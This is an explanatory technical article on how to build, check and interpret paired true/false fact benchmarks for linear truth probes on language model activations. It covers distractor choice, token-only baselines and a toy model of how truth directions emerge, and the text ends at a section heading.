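# Paired true and false fact benchmarks for truth probes: how to build them, check them and read their scores

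## What a paired true/false benchmark is and what a probe reads from it

A paired true/false benchmark is a dataset in which every fact appears twice, once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one, with the rest of the text unchanged. "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Berlin" are one pair. Researchers feed both sentences to a language model, record the numbers it computes while processing them, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to separate true sentences from false ones using only those numbers. They want to know whether the model has a usable internal signal of truth, which would help catch the false answers that language models state fluently and confidently.

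Probes often sort such pairs almost perfectly, but the two statements in a pair differ in more than their truth, since at least one word also differs.

### One pair, followed through the model

A language model first splits its input into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The sentence about Paris has roughly six tokens: "The", "capital", "of", "France", "is", "Paris". The sentence about Berlin differs only in the sixth, which is called the answer token. Berlin is the distractor, the wrong answer that replaces the right one. Rarer names may take up several tokens.

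The model then looks up a vector, which is just a list of numbers, for each token. In the models that matter here the list is about 4,000 numbers long. The vectors pass through a stack of some thirty layers, and every layer adds something to them. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step at layer l, for one token, as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

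Here h(l) is the activation, or hidden state, which is the model's vector for that token after layer l. The term a(l) comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and m(l) comes from a small feed-forward network that processes only that token.

In models of this kind, a token cannot attend to later tokens. The five tokens of "The capital of France is" therefore produce the same activations in both sentences at every layer, and a probe on any of them could not tell Paris from Berlin. The activations first differ at the answer token. Before the first layer, the vector there is just the table entry for "Paris" or "Berlin", which would be the same after "The capital of Japan is". The activation can depend on whether the answer fits the question only after attention has brought in information about France. Based on experiments on 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, an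 older model, Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward networks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject at the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

The probe takes the activation h at the last answer token, after one chosen layer, and computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The list w holds one weight for each number in h. To get w·h, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The constant b is then added, and the function sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the total to a number p between 0 and 1. A total of 2.2 for the Paris sentence gives a p of 0.90, and a total of −1.4 for the Berlin sentence gives a p of 0.20. The benchmark provides the labels, 1 for Paris and 0 for Berlin. Fitting the probe adjusts w and b, but not the language model, over many labelled activations until p is close to the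 label as often as possible.

This is a linear probe because h enters the score only through one weighted sum, and w defines a direction in the space of activations. When true and false statements separate along such a direction, researchers call it a "truth direction", the term that *Truth is Universal* (2024) uses. The direction may represent something other than truth, because the probe is fitted only to the labels and any direction that reproduces them will fit. The value p is also different from the likelihood, which is the probability that the language model itself gives to "Paris" as the next word. A researcher can read the likelihood from the model's output without fitting anything.

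### Accuracy and AUROC

Studies of truth probes commonly report accuracy and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), and a probe can do well on one and poorly on the other. Accuracy is the share of items the probe labels correctly when it labels an item true if p is above a threshold, usually 0.5, and false otherwise. AUROC doesn't use a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking.

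Take six invented scores:

| Statement | Label | p |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris | true | 0.97 |
| The capital of Japan is Tokyo | true | 0.88 |
| The capital of Egypt is Cairo | true | 0.74 |
| The capital of France is Berlin | false | 0.66 |
| The capital of Japan is Seoul | false | 0.58 |
| The capital of Egypt is Nairobi | false | 0.21 |

The true item scores higher in all nine possible pairings of a true item with a false one, since the lowest true score (0.74) is above the highest false score (0.66). The AUROC is therefore 1.0. But at a threshold of 0.5, the probe labels two false items, Berlin and Seoul, as true, so its accuracy is four out of six, or 0.67. Raising the threshold to 0.70 would make it six out of six. A perfect AUROC guarantees that some threshold separates these true and false items, but the probe's threshold may be a different one.

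AUROC compares items across facts as well as within pairs. If Cairo had scored 0.60, it would still have ranked above its partner, Nairobi, but below Berlin. The AUROC would then have dropped to 8/9, even though every pair was still in the right order.

The gap between AUROC and accuracy also appears in published results. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) tested a classifier on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written, about half of them true. With activations from layer 28, AUROC was 0.76, but accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was only 0.64 because the classifier predicted "true" too often. When they used 30% of the sentences to choose a better threshold, it averaged 0.88, and accuracy on the remaining sentences rose to 0.71.

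### Where the design came from

Azaria and Mitchell built the True-False dataset, with 6,084 sentences, because they found no existing dataset of clearly labelled statements on several unrelated topics. For five topics (cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies), they started from a table with one row per item. They used a row's own value to write a true sentence, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and a value from another random row to write a false one, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". If the two values matched, they drew another row. For the sixth topic, general scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote the statements and their opposites, and two people checked them. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier, a small neural network rather than a linear probe, on five topics and tested it on the one left out. It averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7b and 83%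 on Llama 2 7B at the best layer of each. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reran the experiment and got nearly the same figures. The original paper does not specify which token's activation the classifier used, so they had to inspect the code, which showed that it was the last token's.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that each match a correct fact with a false alternative, to test whether they could edit a model's stored facts, for instance by making it treat Pierre Curie's field as medicine. They chose false facts that the model initially scored lower than the correct ones, so that a high score after editing would be evidence that the edit had worked. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, turned these records into 31,960 true and false statements and added sets of their own from fixed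 templates. One template was "The city of [city] is in [country]", with one true and one false sentence for each city. They drew the false country in proportion to how often it was the correct answer for other cities, so that sentences ending in "China" would not be mostly true. Otherwise, a probe could do well just by recognising the country.

### A benchmark of 78 facts

The strictest version of the design, which pairs one prompt with two answers, is also the easiest to examine. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) uses a synthetic set generated from four small banks of facts: the capitals of 30 countries, the symbols of 20 chemical elements, the writers of 20 literary works, and the orbits of 8 planets. Each of the 78 facts yields two items that share a prompt and differ only in the substantive token of the answer, such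 as Paris and Berlin in Aiersilan's example. The final set has 200 true rows and 200 false rows.

Aiersilan ran the benchmark through three chat models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, all in 4-bit form. Storing each weight in four bits instead of the usual sixteen shrinks a model of this size to about 5 GB, so the whole study can run on one consumer graphics card. Each model processed a row's prompt and answer in a single pass, and Aiersilan saved the activation at the last answer token from each layer, including the vector that enters the first layer. Aiersilan then trained a separate linear probe for each layer on 70% of the rows, with 10% for validation and 20% (80 rows) for testing. The published figures are averages over three training runs, at whichever layer did best.

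The benchmark supplies the false answers, such as "Berlin", that the paper calls "hallucinated"; the models did not generate them. The probe therefore scores text the model was given, and that score doesn't measure whether the model would ever have produced the text. Detectors that rely on the model's own free continuations scored near chance on the same rows.

Aiersilan put established datasets through the same procedure. TruthfulQA collects questions that people tend to answer with popular misconceptions, and Aiersilan matched the correct choice for each question with one random incorrect choice. FEVER consists of claims that Wikipedia either supports or refutes. The linear probe's results were as follows, with the models in the order Llama, Mistral, Qwen:

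| Dataset | AUROC | Accuracy at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (78 facts) | 1.00 / 0.998 / 1.00 | 0.933 / 0.913 / 0.963 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.914 / 0.904 / 0.915 | 0.825 / 0.800 / 0.808 |
| FEVER | 0.955 / 0.960 / 0.921 | 0.858 / 0.900 / 0.821 |

On the synthetic set, the probe ranked the items perfectly or almost perfectly but still put between three and seven of the 80 test rows on the wrong side of the threshold. This is a milder form of the problem in the invented table. The errors probably come from where the linear probe's boundary fell rather than from the activations, because a small neural network that Aiersilan fitted to activations from the same models reached an accuracy of 0.975 to 0.992 with almost the same AUROC. On another dataset, HaluEval-QA, which puts a passage of evidence before each question, the linear probe's accuracy was higher, at 0.967 to 0.979, although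 its AUROC was no higher, at 0.997 to 0.998. Quoting only the AUROC of 1.00 therefore overstates how well this probe would work as a detector with its threshold left at 0.5.

The drop from the synthetic set to TruthfulQA and FEVER is harder to interpret. Models of this size have been trained on facts about capitals and chemical symbols many times, so their internal signal of truth may be stronger for those facts. But the synthetic set is also the most uniform of the datasets, with few templates and short answers, which gives a probe more ways to score well without detecting truth. Aiersilan describes the set as offering "the simplest binary signal" of the suite, which fits either explanation.

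### What could have produced the score

An AUROC of 1.00 establishes that some weighted sum of the activation's numbers ranks every true test row above every false one. It leaves open which property that sum picks up. At least five explanations would produce such a score:

- Truth: the activation encodes that the statement is correct, in a form that capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets have in common.
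- The answer token: some words turn up mostly as right answers and others mostly as wrong ones, so recognising the word is enough.
- Subject–answer association: "France" and "Paris" often occur together in text, and the activation registers that closeness whether or not the sentence is true.
- Likelihood: "Paris" is the continuation to which the model itself gives a high probability, and the probe picks up expected against unexpected text.
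- Repeated rows: 78 facts with two items each make only 156 different items, so a set of 400 rows must contain copies, and a probe may meet in the test rows what it has already memorised in training.

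## Choosing the facts and their wrong answers

The builder of a benchmark can rule out some of these explanations, and make others less likely, before anyone fits a probe. How well this works depends mostly on which facts the builder chooses and which wrong answer they pair with each right one.

### Facts the model knows

A model that hasn't learned the capital of Burkina Faso can't distinguish "Ouagadougou" from a wrong answer, so that pair can't show whether the model has a truth signal. Builders therefore want facts that the model has learned. The simplest approach is to use famous ones. Marks and Tegmark kept only cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants, in a list of widely recognised countries, and Aiersilan used capitals and chemical symbols, which are also very well known. A stricter approach is to test whether the model has learned each fact.

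In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how parts of a model react when researchers disable other parts. They needed pairs that the model gets right, so they had the model judge each sentence as true or false. They started from Known-Facts, a corpus of 1,209 true facts (1,208 of them usable) released by Meng and colleagues. Each record holds a subject, a relation, the correct answer and a sentence template. Ahmad and colleagues turned each record into a true sentence and paired it with a false one that gives another answer to the same relation. They put each sentence into a prompt that ends in "Answer:" and compared the model's scores for "true" and "false" as the next word. They averaged each word's score over up to five spellings, such as "True" and "TRUE", and left out any spelling longer than one token.

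A pair is kept only if "true" scores higher than "false" after the true sentence and lower than "false" after the false one. For example, if "true" leads by 2.5 after the true sentence about Paris and "false" leads by 1.1 after the false sentence about Berlin, the pair is kept. It is dropped if "true" also leads after the Berlin sentence, even by 0.1. The main experiments used 478 to 598 pairs, depending on the model, which is fewer than half of the usable records for each model.

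Because both verdicts have to be right, a model that answers "true" to everything would keep no pairs, even though it would get every true sentence right. Random guessing would keep a quarter of the pairs, about 302 out of 1,208, so some lucky guesses probably get through. Asking again in different words would remove many of those.

*A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023), a study of how models behave when a text contradicts what they have memorised, used a completion test instead. It started from ParaRel, a collection of 27,610 facts with handwritten templates, and kept a fact only if GPT-2 XL gave the true answer a higher probability than any other next token. A model rarely passes this test by guessing, because it chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. But the test has a serious drawback for truth probes. In every surviving pair, the true answer is also the model's most likely continuation,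 so truth and likelihood always agree, which the verdict test doesn't require.

After either filter, a probe's score applies only to facts that this model gets right when asked in this way. The verdict test also keeps only pairs that the model judges correctly, so the model's own answers score 100% and no probe can beat them. The set therefore can't show whether probing a model works better than asking it. The surviving pairs also differ between models. When Ahmad and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama-3-8B, they used 240 pairs that both versions judged correctly, against 532 for the chat version alone.

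The pairs that fail the filter are worth keeping in a separate file. If a model wrongly treats Sydney as the capital of Australia, a probe that detects the model's internal signal of truth should disagree with the benchmark's label, while a probe that only recognises answer words should do no worse on that pair than on any other.

### Relations with one right answer

The label "false" is reliable only if the relation has a single correct answer. Chemical symbols meet this condition, as do most capitals, though South Africa has three. The relation "lived in" does not, because a person can live in several countries. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, prompted their models with the true statement "Levi Strauss lived in the U.S." Strauss grew up in Bavaria, so using "Germany" as the wrong answer would produce a true sentence labeled false.

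CounterFact has the same weakness. One of its statements is "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish", but Rudbeck, a seventeenth-century professor, also wrote in Latin, so replacing "Swedish" with "Latin" may not make the statement false. Ahmad and colleagues' method has this problem too, because it excludes only the record's own answer from the draw, not other correct answers. Their filter removes some of the faulty pairs. A model that has learned that Rudbeck used Latin would answer "true" to the supposedly false sentence, and the filter would drop the pair.

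For small sets, checking by hand works better. Marks and Tegmark left out city-states and any city that shared its name with another city on their list. Marks, who speaks Spanish, went through their Spanish-English word list and deleted every word with more than one reasonable translation. Checking by hand is feasible for a few hundred statements but hardly for the thousands in CounterFact.

### The distractor

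The wrong answer should be the same type of thing as the right one. If the false sentences read like "The capital of France is oxygen", a probe can identify them just by detecting that oxygen isn't a city. Most builders draw the wrong answer from the correct answers for other subjects of the same relation, as Ahmad and colleagues did. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* drew four alternatives per fact from the same category in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and favoured those to which GPT-2 XL gave the lowest probability. That suited its purpose, which was to test false statements that the model would never produce from memory. In a truth benchmark, this method would create a large gap in likelihood between the true and false answers, so a probe could score well by detecting likelihood instead of truth.

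The two answers should also have the same number of tokens. The probe reads the last answer token, which is the whole name if the answer is one token long, but only the end of the name if the answer is a longer one like "Ouagadougou". If wrong answers have several tokens more often than right ones, the probe can score well by telling whole names from fragments. Tokens have to be counted with the tokenizer of the model under study, because models split words differently.

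Du and colleagues matched whole sentences token by token. To test whether the extra training that turns a base model into a chat model changes where it stores facts, they copied activations from a true sentence into a false one at each position and averaged the effect over many pairs. This average is meaningful only if the city and the country are at the same positions in every sentence, so they found the most common token pattern in each dataset and kept only the statements that fit it. The pattern for cities was "The", "city", "of", three tokens of city name, "is", "in", one token of country name and a full stop. In statements that one number is larger than another, the first number had three tokens and the second had two for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with four and three for Mistral-7B.

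Between a third and a half of the statements remained. After pairing, the 1,496 city statements yielded 238 pairs for Llama, and the 354 Spanish statements yielded only 25. Tokenizers tend to give a single token to words that are common in text, so requiring one-token country names biases the set towards the countries about which models are most accurate. A probing benchmark only needs the two answers within a pair to have the same token count. Restricting the set to one-token answers is the simplest way to ensure this, but it introduces the same bias.

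How often an answer appears in ordinary text matters for a similar reason. If the right answers are Paris, London and Tokyo and the wrong ones are Vilnius, Maseru and Thimphu, a probe that detects rare words will score very well. Drawing the wrong answers from the list of right answers mostly solves this. Vilnius may then be the wrong answer in one pair and the right answer in another, and the differences in frequency cancel out over the whole set if each name is used equally often as a right and a wrong answer.

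Some builders have a language model write the wrong answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task. Where a dataset came with wrong options, they picked one at random. Where it had only right answers, they mostly asked GPT-4 Turbo for a "reasonable but false answer". An example in their instructions asks where a film was shot, and gives "Fernie Alpine Resort" as the right answer and "Town of Hobbiton, New Zealand" as the false one. Such answers are more plausible than random ones, but this one is also longer than the right answer and contains a comma. Across thousands of rows, a probe could learn to recognise GPT-4's phrasing. For news summaries, Liu and colleagues told the model to exceed the length of the right summary by no more than about five words, which limits the difference in length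 but allows only the false summary to be longer.

It is still reasonable to want plausible wrong answers. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) explains the origin of truth directions using a very small model trained on invented facts, in which every wrong answer is equally likely. The paper acknowledges in its discussion section that real falsehoods are not equally likely. People who get the capital of Australia wrong usually say Sydney, and almost nobody says Lima. A benchmark with randomly chosen wrong answers therefore tests a probe mostly on mistakes that people rarely make.

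### What the answer token gives away

A probe can still succeed by word recognition even if the wrong answers are drawn from the list of right answers. The score it can reach by word recognition alone depends on how the wrong answers are drawn, and for a small set you can calculate it exactly.

Suppose a benchmark has 60 rows, one true and one false for each of 30 countries with different capitals. A token-only baseline is a classifier that receives only the answer token, without the country. Its best strategy is to give each token the label it carries most often in the set.

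Suppose first that the distractors come from a separate pool, say 30 cities that are not capitals. Then an answer is true exactly when it is a capital. The baseline labels "Paris" true and "Lyon" false without access to the country in the question, and it scores 100%.

Now suppose the builder draws each country's distractor independently at random from the other 29 capitals. Every capital still appears exactly once as a right answer, but it may appear as a wrong answer once, several times or never. If it never appears as a wrong answer, the baseline labels it true and gets its one row right. If it appears as a wrong answer once, either label gets one of its two rows right. If it appears as a wrong answer twice or more, "false" gets more rows right. The baseline can therefore get its best score by labelling a capital true only if the builder never drew it as a distractor, and false otherwise.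 This rule gets all 30 false rows right, plus the true rows of the capitals the builder never drew.

How many capitals never come up? Paris is available as a distractor for the 29 countries other than France. Each of these draws misses Paris with probability 28/29, so the chance that all 29 miss it is

(28/29)^29 ≈ 0.361

On average, then, 0.361 × 30 ≈ 10.8 capitals never serve as a wrong answer. The baseline gets 30 + 10.8 = 40.8 of the 60 rows right, and its expected accuracy is

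(1 + 0.361)/2 ≈ 0.68

A particular draw typically lands within about three points of that. Adding facts doesn't help, because the chance that an answer is never drawn as a wrong answer approaches 1/e ≈ 0.368 as the list grows, which gives an accuracy of 68.4%. If the baseline ranks tokens by how rarely the builder drew them, it reaches an AUROC of about 0.76 without using the question.

Finally, suppose that each capital serves exactly once as a right answer and once as a wrong one. Every token then has one true row and one false row, so any label the baseline gives it is right once and wrong once, and the accuracy is exactly 50%. One line of code can do this by shuffling the list and giving each country the next capital in it, with the last country getting the first capital. With four countries, Nairobi could go to France, Tokyo to Kenya, Cairo to Japan and Paris to Egypt.

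| Where the 30 wrong answers come from | Best token-only accuracy on the whole set |
|---|---|
| A separate pool of cities | 100% |
| A random draw from the other 29 capitals | about 68% on average |
| Each capital used exactly once | 50% |

These figures are for a baseline with access to all 60 rows. Splitting the rows into training and test sets changes the results a lookup can achieve.

Aiersilan's description of the 78-fact benchmark gives no rule for choosing the wrong answers. If they came from a separate pool, recognising words could fully explain the AUROC of 1.00. If they were drawn at random from the same bank of capitals as the right answers, recognising words would explain some of the score but not nearly all of it.

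### Lopsided relations

The one-to-one scheme works for capitals because no two countries share one. In many other relations, including some in CounterFact, several subjects share the same answer. For example, a few languages will appear many times in a list of people and their native languages.

Suppose that of 100 people, 60 speak French, 20 English, 10 Russian and 10 Swedish. If the builder draws each wrong answer evenly from the three other languages, French is the right answer 60 times and a wrong answer about 13 times. A baseline that calls French true and everything else false gets 73% of the 200 rows right.

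Meng and colleagues used a weighted draw for CounterFact, taking each false answer from all the ParaRel facts with the same relation, so that common answers should also come up more often as wrong ones. Marks and Tegmark's rule for countries has the same aim. In the invented example, a draw weighted by frequency makes French a wrong answer about 28 times, and the baseline falls to 66%. No way of drawing can bring it down to 50%, because French is right for 60 people and can only be a wrong answer for the other 40. Even if all 40 get French as their wrong answer, the baseline still scores 60%. The same limit applies to any answer that is correct for more than half of the facts in its relation. Aiersilan's eight planets might be an extreme case, because if the items ask what each planet orbits, "Sun" is correct for all eight and can't be used as a wrong answer.

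The builder has to remove facts to restore the balance. Dropping 20 French speakers, which leaves 40 out of 80, is just enough. Everyone else gets French as the wrong answer, and the French speakers get English 20 times, Russian 10 times and Swedish 10 times, so every language is right and wrong equally often. But every pair then sets French against another language, which gives the benchmark fairly little variety. Keeping ten speakers of each language is cleaner because the builder can rotate the wrong answers freely, but it leaves only 40 of the original 100 people. A builder who needs more data can instead keep all the rows and weight them during fitting and scoring, so that the true and false rows of each language count equally.

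### Changing the subject instead of the answer

The two sentences in a pair can also share an answer and differ in subject. Du and colleagues paired "The city of Paris is in France" with "The city of Seattle is in France". Both end in the same word, so a probe can't tell the true sentence from the false one by recognising the last word.

Subjects can cause the same problem as answers. If Paris appears only in true sentences and Seattle only in false ones, a probe at the end of the sentence can still detect which city it was, because attention carries that information forward. The builder therefore has to balance the subjects as carefully as the answers. Du and colleagues didn't need to balance subjects. When they ran out of false sentences with the right country, they reused the last one with further true sentences, which did little harm to their averages. In a probing benchmark, this would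 duplicate rows in the data.

Pairs that change the answer already balance the subjects, since "France" appears once with Paris and once with a wrong capital. The builder can get more out of this by swapping answers between two facts:

| | Paris | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| France | true | false |
| Germany | false | true |

A rule could assign one number to each country and one to each capital, add the two numbers for a sentence, and call the sentence true if the total is above a threshold. When two false sentences are made by swapping the capitals in two true ones, the same four numbers go into both pairs, so the two true totals have the same sum as the two false totals. The true totals therefore can't both be above the threshold while the false totals are both below it, and the rule gets at most three of the four sentences right, or 75%.

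Swapping capitals in twos takes no extra work and largely prevents a probe from scoring well with this kind of rule. The long rotation from the previous example also uses each capital once on each side, but the rule can get 59 of its 60 rows right. The capitals are numbered from 30 down to 1 in the order of the rotation, and each country gets whatever number brings its total with its own capital to half a point above the threshold. The country's wrong answer is the next capital in the rotation, so that total is half a point below the threshold. Only the last country fails, because its wrong answer is the first capital, which has the number 30. Such a rule is a memorised table and would not help with new countries, but a linear probe can learn it if the activation represents the country and the capital separately, even with no information about whether they belong together.

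### Templates

The sentence around the answer has to be grammatical with both the true and the false answer. In "The giraffe is a mammal", "crustacean" can replace "mammal", but "insect" would produce "a insect". Correcting the article to "an" would change the text before the answer, so the pair would no longer share a prompt. Builders can avoid this by using templates without an article before the answer, or by choosing only answers that take the same article.

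ParaRel, and therefore CounterFact, has several handwritten templates for each relation. A fact about an athlete's sport might use "[name] plays the sport of". Templates written for one purpose don't always suit another. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* adjusted ParaRel's templates so that the answer would come right after the template's text. Known-Facts includes prompts that add text to some of the templates, but Ahmad and colleagues didn't use them because the additions didn't produce a well-formed sentence for every record. Instead, they joined the plain template, the answer and a full stop. When Marks and Tegmark adapted CounterFact, they used only the records that make complete sentences, a little under three quarters of the total.

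Using one template per relation keeps the wording constant, so a probe can't use it to predict the label. Using several lets the builder check later whether the probe depends on one phrasing. Either approach works as long as both members of a pair always share a template. If the builder draws templates separately for the true and false rows, the statements with one phrasing could end up mostly true.

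### What matched pairs cannot remove

In a set with one-token answers, one template per pair and balanced tokens, the true and false sentences have the same length, style and topics. Neither the answer token nor the subject predicts the label on its own. The false answers that GPT-4 wrote for Liu and colleagues guarantee none of these properties.

However well the individual words are balanced, the true answer still fits its subject better, and the model usually assigns it a higher probability. In Marks and Tegmark's set of statements about cities, a statement's truth correlates at 0.85 with the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns it. In their set of Spanish translations, the correlation is 0.95. A probe could score very well on either set by separating likely text from unlikely text.

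A builder can remove part of this by asking two questions about the same country. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The largest city in Australia is Sydney" are both true, and swapping the cities makes both false. Each city then appears with Australia in one true sentence and one false one, so the association between Sydney and Australia can't be used to tell which sentences are true. This only works for countries whose capital isn't their largest city, such as Canada, Brazil, Turkey and Nigeria, so the list is short. It also doesn't separate truth from likelihood, because a model that has learned these facts will usually assign a higher probability to "Canberra" than to "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is". Separating them requires sentences in which the probable answer is false, such as "The capital of France is not Paris".

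## Why true and false answers separate along a straight line

Matching the two sentences of a pair removes many shortcuts, but it also makes true and false sentences easier to separate. When the topic, wording and subject are the same, the main systematic difference left is how the answer relates to the prompt. A linear probe can detect even a modest difference if little else varies with it.

### What cancels in a balanced set

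You can split the activation at the end of a sentence into four parts:

h = c + s(subject) + a(answer) + r(subject, answer)

Here c is the part shared by all sentences with this template, s depends only on the country, a depends only on the capital, and r depends on the combination of the two. The split is always possible because r includes whatever the other terms leave out.

Subtracting the activation for Berlin from the one for Paris removes c and s(France):

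h(France, Paris) − h(France, Berlin) = a(Paris) − a(Berlin) + r(France, Paris) − r(France, Berlin)

Each pair's difference still depends on the identity of its two words. But if every capital serves once as a right answer and once as a wrong one, the total over all pairs adds a(Paris) once and subtracts it once, and the same holds for every other capital. These terms cancel, so the average difference is the average of r over right combinations minus its average over wrong ones.

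A probe can use that average difference as its list of weights, w. Whether it works on new facts depends on how much the pairs' differences have in common. Suppose each difference consists of a part of length 1 that all pairs share and a part of length 3 that points in a random direction for each pair. Averaging 30 pairs leaves the shared part at 1 and shrinks the random part to 3/√30 ≈ 0.55. Without a shared part, the average would be mostly noise. A probe with 4,000 weights could still fit a few hundred training rows, because it can fit almost any labels on so few rows, but it would fail on new facts.

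So we need to explain why the activation should represent a match between Tokyo and Japan in the same way as a match between Paris and France.

### How large the difference is

The best-known evidence of a shared part comes from plots that Marks and Tegmark made in 2023. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Although the method doesn't use the labels, true and false statements separated visibly in the first two components in LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B. The first component of the city statements also separated true from false in other datasets, including less uniform ones.

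The plots show that variation tied to truth, or to something correlated with it, is large compared with the other variation in the dataset. Marks and Tegmark built their datasets so that little else would vary. They also took the activation at the full stop after each statement. At the last word, the top components sometimes captured the word itself, so sentences ending in "China" formed a cluster whether or not they were true. In the smaller LLaMA-2-7B, statements comparing two numbers clustered by surface features such as the word "eighty".

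Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, applied a similar method to the differences within pairs. He took the single direction along which these differences are largest overall, and used labels only to decide which end of it meant "true". He then compared this axis with an ordinary linear probe on pairs that neither had seen. The AUROC figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, were:

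| Dataset | Pairs | Single axis | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts (capitals, symbols, authors, currencies) | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 |

With the labels shuffled within pairs, the same procedure averaged 0.588 on the common facts. That score is above 0.5 because the procedure picks the best of 29 layers, but far below 0.938.

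The last row matters most for anyone building a benchmark. Mixing two kinds of material barely lowered the score of the probe, which can combine several directions, but it lowered the score of the single direction by 0.15. A single direction works well partly because the facts are alike. Aiersilan's measurements, made without fitting a probe, are consistent with this. The distance between the average true and average false activations grew most steeply across layers on the synthetic set. That set is the most uniform, but it probably also has the best-known facts.

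### A model that checks answers against memory

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose a mechanism that would mark every match in the same way. A language model learns only to predict the next token, so it would develop a truth signal only if that helped with prediction. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones, so a model that detects one false claim in a text can expect more of them.

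Their evidence from real text is a corpus of news articles in which annotators judged 71,274 events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% were judged false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if false events were distributed at random. This is weaker support than it appears, because "certainly false" in this type of annotation means that the article presents the event as not having happened. For example, if an article correctly reports that talks did not take place, the talks are labeled certainly false even though the article's statement is true.

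The toy model learns from sequences of four tokens: a subject, an answer, a second subject and a second answer. With probability ρ both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random, so the model can predict the second answer better if it detects whether the first is correct. With many possible answers, the gain approaches the binary entropy of ρ, which is one bit per sequence when half the sequences are true and only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

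The model has one attention layer and no feed-forward network. In the version that the paper analyses mathematically, attention simply averages over the tokens so far. Every word has one coordinate, e, that marks its presence in the text and another, u, that raises its score as the next word. After training, the layer does two things:

- For a subject such as France, it adds u(Paris), which is the remembered answer, and subtracts e(France).
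- For an answer such as Berlin, it adds e(Germany), which is the subject that Berlin belongs to, and subtracts u(Berlin).

Write x for the subject, y for the answer in the text, g(x) for the correct answer to x, and g⁻¹(y) for the subject to which y is correct. The two contributions add up to

ζ(x, y) = −α₁e(x) + α₂e(g⁻¹(y)) + β₁u(g(x)) − β₂u(y)

where the α's and β's are positive numbers that training determines. Setting them all to 1 shows what happens:

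| Subject and answer | ζ | Squared length |
|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | −e(France) + e(France) + u(Paris) − u(Paris) = 0 | 0 |
| France, Berlin | −e(France) + e(Germany) + u(Paris) − u(Berlin) | 4 |
| Germany, Paris | −e(Germany) + e(France) + u(Berlin) − u(Paris) | 4 |

If the answer matches the remembered one, all the terms cancel. Otherwise, four terms remain, each adding 1 to the squared length. For other coefficients, some terms may also remain for the true pair, but its squared length is always smaller than the false pair's by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

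### From a length to a direction

A linear probe cannot yet detect a difference in length. The second and third rows of the table are exact opposites, and the true pair lies at zero, halfway between them. Any weighted sum that scores one false pair below zero must score the other above zero, so no threshold can put both on the same side of the true pair. The swapped capitals caused the same problem for a rule that adds a number for the country to a number for the capital. So far, the toy model's activation is also a sum of a subject part and an answer part.

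Layer normalisation, a standard step in language models, gets past the obstacle. In its simplest form, it divides a vector by its own length. The activation at the answer token contains e(y) for the answer itself, a coordinate p that marks the second position in the sequence, and half of ζ, because attention averages over two tokens. (The toy model also has terms for position that cancel in the simplest case.) The squared length is therefore

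- true pair: 1 + 1 + 0 = 2
- false pair: 1 + 1 + 4/4 = 3

The coordinate p equals 1 in every sequence before normalisation. Afterwards, it is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for every true pair and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for every false one. A probe that uses only this coordinate and a threshold of 0.64 gets every pair right, for any subject and any answer. Ravfogel and colleagues prove the general result as their Theorem 2: without normalisation no linear separator exists at the answer token, and with it one does. (Their proof drops the factor of one half when it computes the lengths, which would give 6 instead of 3 for the false pair here. The conclusion is the same.)

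Normalisation also makes the signal useful for prediction. After a true first statement, it divides by a smaller length, which leaves larger scores, so the model assigns a higher probability to its stored answer for the second subject. After a false first statement, the stored answers for the two subjects get equal scores.

### What happens during training

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a less restricted version, in which the word vectors and the attention pattern could change too. The training data covered 512 subjects, and 99% of the sequences were true. Within about 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the facts and completed over 99% of the true sequences correctly. It was then as confident in the remembered answer after a false statement as after a true one. Linear separation appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches, after about a million sequences. At roughly the same time,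 the model became less confident in the remembered answer after a false statement.

The model therefore needed some false sequences, as well as memorised facts, to develop a truth direction. Separation emerged later when only one sequence in a thousand was false, and in this version it never emerged when all of them were true.

Real probes usually take the activation at the answer, which complicates comparing them with the trained one-layer model. In that model, the signal was strong at the second subject, with an AUROC of about 0.9, but at the first answer the AUROC never exceeded 0.62, whatever the model size or number of facts. The model needs the signal only where it predicts the second answer. In most three-layer runs, the signal did form at the first answer, and attention then copied it forward.

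### How far this carries over to real models

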